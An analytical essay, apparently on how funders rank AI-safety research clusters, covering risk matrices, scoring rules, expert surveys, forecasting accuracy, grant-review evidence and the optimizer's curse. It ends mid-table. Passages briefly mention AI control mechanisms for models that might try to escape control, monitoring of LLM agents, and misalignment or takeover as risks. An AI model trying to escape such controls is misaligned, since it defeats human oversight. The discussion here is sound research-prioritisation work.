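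Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the same failure in real data. They used Canadian figures for the frequency of 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, and rated severity themselves in powers of ten. Frequency and severity had the strong negative correlation that Cox's example depends on (−0.81), yet the matrix sorted the actual infections correctly. The reversal appeared only when they added four invented infections, generated from a curve fitted to the data. The "low" category did contain risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirmed another of Cox's criticisms. They advise keeping the matrix to inform decisions, but not letting it determine them.

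This is only mildly reassuring, because the infections left most of the middle of the matrix empty, where reversals would show up. Vatanpour and colleagues say that this limited their test. A paper on risk matrices in the oil industry, summarised by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, found no published study showing that the matrices improve decisions.

In *Improving risk matrices*, Levine (2012) proposed logarithmic axes, where each category stands for a fixed multiple of the one below, so that a matrix can better separate hazards that differ enormously in size. The security panel's conversion works in much the same way for ratings of 3 and above. If each step on a scale means ten times as much, adding the category numbers corresponds to multiplying the quantities, so an organiser who believes in such a scale should add the ratings for importance and tractability rather than multiply them.

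Cox's worst case doesn't fit the survey well, because areas that scored high for importance mostly scored high for tractability too. His criticism applies more among the important areas, where hard security problems compete with easier testing work and a funder has to weigh importance against tractability.

### Where one cluster ends

Splitting a cluster can improve its rank even if nothing about the work changes. The security panel's measure of cost-effectiveness divides importance by effort × (existing efforts + 1). A cluster with four existing efforts could be split into two halves with two each. If raters give each half the same importance and effort as the whole, the divisor falls from five times the effort to three times, and each half scores two thirds more than the original. Careful raters who halved both importance and effort would produce the same increase, because the ratio between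 the two would stay the same.

Dividing the cluster produces a gain because the formula counts efforts without measuring their size. Suppose each of the four existing efforts costs as much as the new one would. In the undivided cluster, the new effort would be a fifth of the total. In each half, the new effort costs half as much and the two existing efforts cost the same as before, so its share of the total cost is still a fifth. The formula gives it a third because it counts the new effort as one of three. Weighting existing work by cost would remove this advantage, but only where the organisers know how much is spent on each effort.

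The security panel's organisers merged three information-sharing projects after participants had scored them separately, so no one scored the combined area. It ranks second for importance because of the project on government threat intelligence, and sixth for cost-effectiveness because of the one on incident-reporting protocols. If the organisers had merged the projects before scoring, the combined area would have included the existing efforts on all three, minus any overlap, and might well have missed the cost-effectiveness list.

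O'Brien and colleagues also had to decide where one research area ended and another began. Evaluations of hacking ability ranked fifth in the survey, and "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities", which the questionnaire described as threat modelling and evaluation, ranked ninth. The two are in different categories but overlap considerably, so a programme that gave every top-ten area a grant would pay for some of the same work twice. Data-centre security, which ranked 34th, is a single entry that covers encrypted computation, secure enclaves, intruder detection, access rules and supplier checks, several of which are also separate entries. Because $10 million would have to cover all of this work, it looks like a smaller sum than it would for a narrower entry.

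No published study seems to have tested whether people rating research priorities allow for the breadth of a cluster. Experiments on probability judgement give some reason to doubt that they do, because people tend to give an event a higher total probability when its parts are listed separately than when they see only a single heading. The security panel's scores hint at the same problem. On the original scale, raters gave the narrow project on reporting protocols a mean of 3.93 and the much broader one on information-sharing organisations 4.00, though they may have thought the protocols were the valuable part. If scores barely fall as clusters get narrower, dividing a subject more finely gives it more chances to rank near the top.

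O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately left governance and social research off the list, concentrating on work on or around the model itself. This made the survey manageable, but it means the ranking doesn't show whether, for example, verifying international agreements should be funded before interpretability.

### Sums, deadlines and thresholds

The survey's tractability question specifies $10 million and two years, which puts slow or expensive work at a disadvantage. O'Brien and colleagues say they chose those terms to advise funders on near-term marginal spending.

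The size of the disadvantage depends on how returns grow with spending. Suppose that spending $10 million on one cluster averts 2 units of harm, and spending $30 million averts 3. A second cluster needs a $25 million laboratory before it averts any harm, but spending $30 million on it averts 12 units. Experts who knew all this would still rate the first cluster higher if asked what $10 million would achieve. But a fund that can spend $30 million on one cluster would avert four times as much harm by choosing the second.

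The question also asks for "measurable" advancements, which may favor research on testing. That research produces scores, so its progress is easy to measure, whereas a proof that rules out one theory of safe systems may be a real advance that few people could measure. Several respondents praised evaluation methodology for offering many chances of measurable progress. The question's wording probably explains part of the survey's finding that experts prefer practical evaluation to theory.

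The importance question's threshold for severe harm, 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, has the opposite fault of not separating harms just above it from much larger ones. Someone who expects one area to prevent an accident that kills 200 people and another to prevent the loss of a whole country can honestly answer "strongly agree" to both. The question also doesn't specify whether raters should add up many small harms that each fall below the threshold, so these may count for nothing if a rater doesn't add them up.

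Asking raters about two or three sums and deadlines would help more than searching for the right sum and deadline. A programme might ask what $2 million, $10 million and $50 million would each achieve over two years and over five. A steep rise in estimated impact between sums would suggest a minimum useful grant size, while little change would suggest that the cluster needs only a small grant. However, the questionnaire would be several times as long, and it was already hard to find three raters for some areas of the survey.

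### Clusters that change each other's value

Both panels asked about each item separately, and even perfect answers to separate questions can produce a poor portfolio. Suppose two clusters each develop a way to catch dangerous actions by AI agents. Either method alone would catch 60 of the 100 expected incidents, and the two miss incidents independently of each other. A third cluster would prevent 40 incidents of another kind. Scored separately, the clusters get 60, 60 and 40. But a programme that can fund two clusters would prevent 84 incidents by choosing the two with the highest scores, because the second method would catch only 24 of the 40 incidents that the first missed. Funding one of the monitoring methods and the third cluster would prevent 100.

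Some pairs in the survey may overlap in this way. O'Brien and colleagues note an important overlap between monitoring LLM agents, ranked fourth, and control mechanisms for untrusted models, ranked 15th. Control mechanisms are ways to keep a system safe even if it tries to escape control. Neither score measures how far one makes the other redundant, which is a technical question.

Measurement is the opposite case because it makes other clusters more effective. Suppose a measurement cluster would prevent only 5 incidents by itself but would double the number any other cluster prevents, because researchers could drop failing methods sooner. Two other clusters would prevent 40 and 30 incidents. Measurement ranks last when the clusters are scored separately, but funding it with the first cluster would prevent 85 incidents, compared with 70 for the two leaders together. The test environments in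 the multi-agent research agenda are meant to help other research in this way. In the survey, evaluation methodology ranked high, at 14th, and one respondent's comment suggests that at least some raters considered its benefits for other work. It is unclear how many did, or whether they counted the same benefit again when they rated the areas that would receive it.

Dependence can also reduce a cluster's value. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would help developers build more capable systems and so offset the gain in safety. The respondent proposed directing support to independent researchers and academic laboratories. If the worry is sound, the cluster's value depends on who gets the grant, which a single score for the whole cluster does not show.

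### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to avoid arbitrary scales is to ask experts for estimates in natural units. An expert would estimate how much an extra $10 million would reduce the chance of a specified disaster by a specified year, giving low, middle and high figures, instead of rating tractability from 1 to 5. The answers would not depend on how a questionnaire is numbered, and dividing them by the cost would give the harm avoided per dollar, which funders want to compare.

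Some discretion remains even then. If nine experts expect a cut of 0.1 percentage points and the tenth expects a cut of 10 points, the ordinary average is 1.09 and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 0.16. The choice of average changes the estimate nearly sevenfold, much as the choice between 5 and 100 did in the security panel. A fund that deals with both deaths and financial losses must also make a value judgement to put them on one scale. Experts with no basis for a number will still give one if the form has a field for it. Ranges make such ignorance more visible, provided the programme publishes them and doesn't just rank the middle figures.

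Sensitivity tests are cheaper, because they need no new answers. The organisers recalculate the ranking under several plausible rules and see which places hold. Here are the ranks of four survey areas under four rules, with an equals sign for ties:

| Rule | Forecasting new abilities | LLM reasoning | Evaluation methodology | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, scale 1–5 | 1 | 12 | 14 | 44 |
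| Product, scale 0–4 | 1 | 14 | 13 | 48 |
| Sum of the two means | 1 | 9= | 14 | 36= |
| Lower of the two means | 2= | 35= | 8= | 67= |

The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal for areas with uneven scores but little for the survey's ten leading areas, which all stay in the top ten under each rule, counting ties. Comparing the rules can't reveal errors by the raters or a badly drawn cluster, because every rule uses the same list, questions and answers.

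The organisers could draw clusters of equal cost, each large enough to use, say, $5 million well. No subject would then gain places merely by being split into smaller pieces, and raters would compare like with like. However, some problems, such as developing a secure chip, can't be divided to fit that budget, and a cluster assembled from unrelated leftovers to reach $5 million is hard to rate. Costs in a young field are also uncertain, so the clusters would be only roughly equal. A simpler check is to have a second group draw up its own list, ask similar raters to score both, and see whether the same subjects come out on top.

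Only an explicit causal model properly handles dependence. It sets out the steps from research to avoided harm: a grant produces a test, the test exposes a fault, the developer repairs it, and an accident doesn't happen. Two clusters that work on the same step then compete, and a cluster that improves several steps gets credit for all of them. Security engineers use a version of this called an attack tree, which breaks an attack into the smaller steps that would make it succeed. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) came from a team that was building RISKEE, a quantitative alternative to matrices based on attack trees.

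Models of this kind get large quickly. Eighteen clusters form 153 pairs and the survey's 105 sub-areas form 5,460, not counting groups of three. A programme could include only the dozen or so clusters with a realistic chance of funding and ask experts only about the links they expect to be strong. It would still need a model that the experts accept. Experts disagree about the steps that would lead to loss of control over advanced AI, so for that risk the programme would have to build two or three rival models and check whether any cluster does well in all of them.

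## How accurate expert estimates are for poorly understood risks

The value of a grant rests on three estimates, and experts can get each of them wrong separately. Let H be the harm to expect from a risk if nobody solves the problem behind it. Let r be the share of that harm that a solution would prevent if everyone used it, and g the share of the way to a solution that the grant pays for. Roughly,

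harm averted = H × r × g

Importance is H × r, and tractability is g for a given sum of money. A single importance rating therefore combines estimates of H and r, which require different knowledge. A virologist may have a good idea of how likely an engineered pandemic is without knowing how well chatbot filters would prevent one.

The errors multiply too. If each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly 7. If H is typically wrong by a factor of 10 instead, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16. However, if experts overstate every risk tenfold, the order of the clusters and the best division of a fixed budget stay the same. A programme therefore needs only estimates that are accurate relative to each other, which is a weaker requirement than accurate probabilities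 but still hard to check.

### How large the risks are

In the 2026 Delphi study, 272 experts estimated H for 24 kinds of AI risk. According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the research group MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland convened the panel, whose members came from 37 countries. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw the group's answers and one another's comments.

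Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). They did this for two scenarios covering the next five years: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

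MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10 per cent for five and at or above 5 per cent for all 24. These are the five risks with the highest mean severity:

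| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

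The intervals overlap so much that the order within the top five means little. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty in the panel's mean, and individual experts' answers varied far more. With about 100 raters, the interval for dangerous capabilities implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. A spread that wide around a mean of 21.5 usually comes from many answers near zero and a minority far above the mean.

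Two further rounds did not remove this disagreement. Most experts expected harm around the "substantial" level, but they remained sharply divided over how likely catastrophic harm was, especially for unprecedented risks such as misalignment. Even agreement would have been weak evidence of accuracy, since everyone had seen the same feedback. The organisers also filled in each person's earlier answers, so leaving an estimate unchanged took no effort.

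Mean severity is also a poor guide to H because it can rank a risk with far more expected deaths below one with fewer. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with a risk that has a 20 per cent chance of being negligible, 30 per cent minor, 30 per cent substantial, 15 per cent severe and 5 per cent catastrophic. With the levels numbered from 1 to 5, this risk has a mean of 2.55, while a risk certain to be substantial would score 3.00. On the study's scale, "substantial" means at most 99 deaths. A 5 per cent chance of more than a million deaths amounts to over 50,000 expected deaths, so the lower-scoring risk is at least 500 times as large by this measure.

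The panel's ranking of risks also changed with the question asked. When all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, but it ranked 20th by severity. Some experts may have chosen risks outside their own field, or had in mind harms that the severity scale measures poorly.

Recruitment may have raised the estimates, because many participants responded to an invitation or volunteered, and people who worry about AI have more reason to do either. In one survey of AI researchers in general, only 3 per cent named existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future) as their greatest worry about AI. This difference doesn't show which group is right. Another survey found that the AI experts who were least concerned about catastrophe also knew least about the main safety arguments. The arguments may persuade people who hear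 them, or people who are already worried may look for them.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Even the estimates with mitigations in place would imply a chance of at least 80 per cent across all 24 risks.

The panel never estimated that combined probability, and no expert had to hold all 18 views at once. MIT Sloan reported that the researchers warned against adding up the figures, which are not independent because the categories overlap. If a developer rushed out a model to beat a rival, and criminals used it to disable several countries' power grids, that one event could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

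Overlap between the risks can greatly lower the combined estimate. If the 18 risks were really six independent events, each listed under three names and each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. If every catastrophe that counted under any heading also counted under the most likely one, dangerous capabilities, the chance would equal the 21.5 per cent estimate for that risk, which is the lowest it can be if the individual estimates are right. The panel's estimates are therefore coherent, but they fit a wide range of views about how dangerous the next five years are.

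A programme that used these estimates to divide money would still count the same event several times. If each cluster's share followed its probability of catastrophe, the attack on the power grids would attract money under three headings. To prevent this, the organisers would have to ask about distinct events, or about how likely two risks are to lead to the same disaster.

Vasco Grilo raised a different objection in a comment on Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the Effective Altruism Forum post in which one of the researchers announced the results. He asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would change little, he suggested, AI might have become associated with every risk only because people now use it for practically everything.

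The objection applies most strongly to the financial threshold. The organisers first set it at $10 billion and raised it to $100 billion after pilot testing, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. If an expert added up losses over time, $20 billion a year would still reach the higher threshold in five years. Some of those losses would happen without AI. H should include only the harm that AI adds, and a questionnaire could isolate that harm by asking for the probability of each disaster both with current AI development and with AI frozen at its present level.

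### What a solution would prevent

The difference between the study's two scenarios looks like an estimate of r. Mitigations lowered mean severity by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, depending on the risk. They cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, and the chance from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* lets readers compare risks by how much mitigation changes their severity, and a funder could easily mistake that comparison for a list of where research would help most.

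The mitigated scenario describes what governments and companies would do, much of which may need no new research, so the fall in estimated risk under that scenario doesn't measure the benefit of research funding. The study also described the scenario briefly and gave no budget, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. Large risks also have more room to fall, and the researchers say that their design cannot separate this effect from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce.

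The gap between the two scenarios can even rank risks in the wrong order for research funding. Suppose known measures would cut risk A from 20 per cent to 10, but companies refuse to pay for them. Nobody knows how to reduce risk B, so it stays at 12 per cent in both scenarios. The gap is 10 points for A and zero for B. Yet research might do little about A, because the obstacle is money, while a discovery that halved B would remove 6 points.

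The risk that remains after mitigation is a better starting point, since further research could remove no more than that. But the five largest remaining risks are all 11 or 12 per cent, which is too close to rank. These figures also leave out the value of research that makes existing measures cheaper, so that more companies adopt them.

Experts give more useful answers when asked about specific measures. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute put such questions to 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). The median specialist estimated a 0.3 per cent chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI systems matched a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.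 It fell back to 0.4 per cent if developers also protected their models against misuse and governments made companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Those answers imply that the package would remove about 73 per cent of the risk in a world with such capable AI. Nobody can check that figure yet, but one part of the forecast that could be checked was wrong. The typical participant did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but tests found that a model had already done so in 2025.

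### The record of forecasters

The same institute had earlier compared experts and superforecasters on a wider set of dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). Between June and October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of disasters over the coming decades. They worked alone at first, then in teams, and could earn money for arguments that persuaded others.

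The two groups ended far apart. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 1 per cent. Few people changed their minds, even among those who took part most actively. For particular causes of extinction, the medians were:

| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Specialists in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
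| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Experts' estimates of the chance of extinction are about 8 times as high as superforecasters' for AI and nuclear war, but 100 times as high for engineered pathogens. If the ratio were the same for every risk, a funder could ignore the dispute. But the experts consider extinction from AI three times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, while the superforecasters consider it 38 times as likely. A programme that covered both risks would therefore divide its money very differently depending on which group it believed.

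More debate did little to bring estimates closer together. In a later project, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of reading and discussion. The worried group finished with a median estimate of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12 per cent. By the end, the participants understood each other's arguments much better, but they still disagreed, mostly about how the world tends to work, for instance how quickly societies adapt to a new danger. Few events in the next several years would settle that disagreement.

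The tournament's estimates are much lower than those in the Delphi study. Tournament participants gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for catastrophes by 2030. But they were estimating disasters that would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi panel's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The different definitions account for some of the gap, but nobody has measured how much.

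By mid-2025 the tournament's short-run questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given probabilities of 7 to 20 per cent to the best scores that AI systems actually achieved on three standard tests, and experts had given 21 to 44 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent.

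The institute now runs a standing panel of several hundred specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the panel's median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress, so the error has lasted through several years of feedback. Relying on superforecasters instead would not correct this error. They have a good general record and give lower estimates of catastrophe than experts do, but they were further from the truth on the pace of AI.

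Predicting AI test scores accurately is weak evidence that someone can predict disasters accurately. Someone can predict a score by extending a trend, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who uses a system, what defences exist and how governments react to early accidents. In the tournament, views on long-run risk did not differ noticeably between people who did well on short-run questions and people who did badly, so the results do not favour either side.

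Waiting to see whether the disasters happen gives little evidence about which estimates are accurate. If the 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent estimates for AI are spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of getting through any three years safely is about 99.9 per cent on the specialists' estimate and 99.99 per cent on the superforecasters'. Three safe years would therefore barely help to decide between them. The Delphi panel gave a much higher estimate, 21.5 per cent, for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by September 2030. If none has happened by then, that will favour a forecaster who said 1 per cent over the panel, but only by odds of about 1.26 to 1.

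### What reviewers know about research

Estimates of g, how far a grant advances a solution, have the longest track record because science funders have kept proposal scores for decades. The evidence on their accuracy is mixed.

Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 cancer research proposals under the procedures of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). On average, two ratings of the same proposal were no closer than two ratings of different proposals. Individual reviewers gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, but they didn't agree with each other on how many weaknesses a given score stood for.

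All 25 proposals were good, which makes the result less damning. The NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva et al., 2021) showed that a measure of agreement can fall to zero when proposals differ little in quality, even if the same reviewers could separate good proposals from bad ones. A ranking of issue clusters could have a similar problem, because organisers usually remove the least promising candidates before scoring.

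Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so other researchers have compared scores with results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They adjusted for the applicant's record, field and institution, since well-known scientists get both better scores and more citations. Even then, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer later patents, so reviewers had seen something in the proposals that the applicants' records did not show.

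Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent, because the NIH now funds few proposals with worse scores. Among these, scores hardly separated productive grants from unproductive ones.

The two findings are compatible. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a mediocre one but not the very best from the nearly best, and a selective funder mostly has to choose among strong proposals. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, so many of its close decisions were probably of this kind. Some funders have concluded that they should draw lots among the leading proposals.

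Neither study could test how rejected proposals would have turned out, because the NIH did not fund them. If reviewers are good at recognising hopeless work, the studies do not capture the reviewers' main achievement. Citations also measure attention from other scientists, and a paper can be widely cited without making anyone safer. The evidence therefore covers only part of g for a shared programme on AI risk.

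Scoring a cluster of grants may be easier than scoring a single project, because the luck of individual projects tends to cancel out across the cluster. It may also be harder, because a project reviewer can examine a plan, a budget and a named team, while someone rating "interpretability" has to imagine what an average grantee would do with the money.

### A ranking method with a long history

Health researchers have ranked research questions by expert score since the 2000s. They use the CHNRI method, which the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative developed for funders who had to choose among hundreds of possible studies. Specialists propose questions, then judge each one, usually on whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help the poorest.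 A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and the average is the question's priority score.

CHNRI comes closer than most methods to estimating H, r and g separately, since its answerability criterion resembles g and its effectiveness criterion resembles r. H is also better known in CHNRI's field, because health ministries count how many children die of pneumonia each year and experts can start from those counts.

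Despite dozens of applications, no published study seems to have checked whether questions that ranked high went on to prevent more disease than questions that ranked low. Such a test would be hard to interpret because funders who follow a ranking put more money into the top questions, which would then produce more results even if the order were random. A fair test would need similar funding for some low-ranked questions, which few funders would provide just for an experiment.

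Researchers cannot compare the accuracy of individual and collective predictions until the outcomes are known, so Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues tested existing knowledge instead in the fifth paper of the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (2016). They gave groups of about 160 medical students factual questions on medicine, general knowledge and astronomy. The group's median answer was more accurate than about four fifths of individual answers in medicine, and over nine tenths in astronomy, which the students had not studied.

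The mean did much worse, and at least three quarters of individual answers were closer to the truth than it was. A few wild guesses can shift a mean a long way but have little effect on a median. The Delphi study reported panel means, and a minority with very high estimates will have raised them, although no answer could exceed 100 per cent.

The students' results support pooling answers, but they are weak evidence for using pooled estimates to rank research. Each question had a correct answer that somebody knew, and different students' errors could cancel out. Specialists who have read the same papers and attended the same conferences may all be wrong in the same direction about a new field, in which case a larger panel only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

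### Testing the experts first

A funder can also test experts before relying on them. In the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed for assessing technical risks, experts answer the questions that matter along with *seed questions*. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding.

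The analysts then give each expert two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, compares where the true values fall in the expert's ranges with where they should fall. An expert who answers ten seed questions should capture about nine true values between the low and high figures. A well-calibrated expert would capture four or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests, so a result that poor shows overconfidence. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because anyone can capture the truth by making every range enormous. The analysts multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight. An expert whose accuracy is below a set minimum gets a weight of zero, so their answers to the important questions have no effect on the result.

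Many specialists give inaccurate probabilities even when answering questions about their own fields. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 professional applications of the Classical Model with 320 experts. For 227 of the experts, a standard statistical test rejected, at the 5 per cent level, the hypothesis that their stated probabilities were accurate.

Weighting experts by performance seems to help. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) extended the data to 530 experts and 580 seed questions and compared ways of producing a single best estimate. Performance weighting improved on a simple average of the experts' medians by 65 per cent. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved on it by 46 per cent, so much of the benefit came from asking for ranges. The researchers also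 shuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain the differences between experts.

Critics have asked how well performance weights work on questions not used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights on seed questions he had held back and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Later analyses with more data favoured performance weights, but by less than tests on the questions used to set them had suggested. With only ten or so seed questions, an expert's weight depends partly on luck.

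The larger difficulty for AI risk is finding suitable seed questions, which must draw on the same knowledge as the questions that matter. An engineer who estimates how often a type of valve will fail can be tested on failure records for similar valves. No such record exists for AI takeovers or pandemics that AI helped to cause, so an expert's estimate of H can't be tested this way. Scores on AI tests could supply many seed questions, but in the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had little connection to views about long-run danger. Many experts will also already know last year's scores because the field moves fast, which makes those scores less useful as seed questions.

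Better test questions are available for r and g. Before a laboratory publishes a trial of a safeguard, a programme could ask experts what share of attacks the safeguard will stop. It could also ask reviewers which grantees will meet their first milestones, then compare the answers with reports a year later. Incident records offer a partial check on the less severe end of H. MIT Sloan describes an AI Incident Tracker with more than 1,400 entries, and organisers could ask experts how many incidents of each kind will appear in the next six months. Changes in reporting would affect those counts, so an expert who predicts the harm correctly might still get the count wrong.

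A programme that makes grants every year could easily collect several dozen such questions, because the results of its own projects would answer them. It could then give less weight to reviewers who overestimate what $1 million achieves, and use the same records to learn which clusters tend to achieve less than expected. The reviewers' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is would remain untested, so the programme would have to choose whose estimates to use, or compare the budgets that different estimates imply.

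## Why the top of a noisy ranking misleads

Even if a panel's scores are unbiased, so that on average they neither overrate nor underrate any cluster, the cluster with the highest score will tend to be worse than its score suggests. A cluster can come first because it is good or because its raters happened to be generous, so a funder who always picks the top cluster will tend to pick one that was overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this tendency in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

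Let w be the cluster the funder chooses and b the cluster with the highest true value. The funder chooses the cluster with the highest score, so w scores at least as high as b. The score of b equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as w's. So the score of w is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and it is higher on average if errors ever put the wrong cluster first.

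If three options are all truly worth zero and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their simulation, reported that when the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the highest estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The original paper gave this average overestimate as 0.22.

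If every score is equally noisy, the highest is still the best guess, so the funder chooses sensibly but expects too much. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a 2007 paper on the same bias, makes this point. The excess optimism can still do harm in a shared programme, because contributors who believe the estimate may contribute money that would do more good elsewhere.

When some scores are noisier than others, picking the top score leads to worse choices. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effectiveness was drawn from the same distribution. For half of them, the errors in the estimates were four times as large as for the rest. The charity with the highest estimate came from the noisy half 93 per cent of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Picking the highest estimate from the other half instead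 saved nearly twice as many lives.

### Clusters with few raters

In a survey of experts, the noisiest estimates are for the clusters that few people rated. If individual ratings of a cluster have a standard deviation of σ, the mean of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If σ is 0.9 points, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.52 points with three raters and 0.23 with sixteen.

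In the 2025 survey of research areas by O'Brien and colleagues, eight areas have importance scores based on only three raters each. Three of these areas scored 4.67 or more, and the other five scored 2.67 or less. The five areas with at least 14 raters all scored between 3.80 and 4.38. Respondents chose whole categories to rate, so the same three people may have rated several of the eight areas, and those scores may not be independent. Still, the highest and lowest scores in this survey mostly belong to the areas with the fewest raters.

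### Pulling scores towards the average

The usual correction is *shrinkage*, which pulls a noisy score towards the group average, and pulls harder the less data it rests on. Let m be the average score of all the clusters, and let τ² be the variance of their true values. A cluster's score differs from m partly because the cluster really is better or worse than average, and partly because of rater noise with variance σ²/n. The funder wants to keep some fraction k of the difference:

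adjusted score = m + k × (score − m)

If k is too small, the funder throws away real differences, at an average squared cost of (1 − k)²τ². If k is too large, the funder keeps noise, at a cost of k²σ²/n. The sum of the two costs is smallest when

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

When a cluster has many raters, k is close to 1 and the score hardly changes, but when it has very few, the adjusted score stays close to the average. If every cluster has the same number of raters, all the scores shrink toward the average by the same factor and their order doesn't change.

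We can calculate most of these quantities from the survey's published results. The 76 importance scores have a mean of 3.82 and a variance of 0.435. The typical variance among raters is unknown, because O'Brien and colleagues published it for only 15 areas, chosen for unusually strong agreement or disagreement. If the standard deviation among raters is 0.9, rater noise accounts for 0.15 of the 0.435, which leaves 0.285 for real differences between areas, or a standard deviation of 0.53.

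Forecasting new abilities averaged 5.00 across three raters, so k is 0.51 and the adjusted score is 4.43. Monitoring LLM agents averaged 4.67 across nine raters, so k is 0.76 and the adjusted score is 4.47. The adjustment therefore puts monitoring LLM agents ahead by 0.04.

The reversal depends on the assumed standard deviation of 0.9 and disappears below about 0.82. The nine ratings for monitoring had a standard deviation of only 0.71, and if that were typical, forecasting would stay ahead, 4.62 to 4.55. Ratings probably do vary less near the top of a scale that stops at 5. Using each area's own standard deviation would not help, because three identical ratings have a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would treat a perfect score from three people as certain.

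Shrinkage matters more for tractability, where the 76 scores lie closer together. On the same assumption, noise accounts for nearly two thirds of their variance, compared with about a third for importance. Adjusting both scores before multiplying them changes the survey's ranking considerably:

| Area | Raters (importance) | Published rank | Adjusted promise | Adjusted rank |
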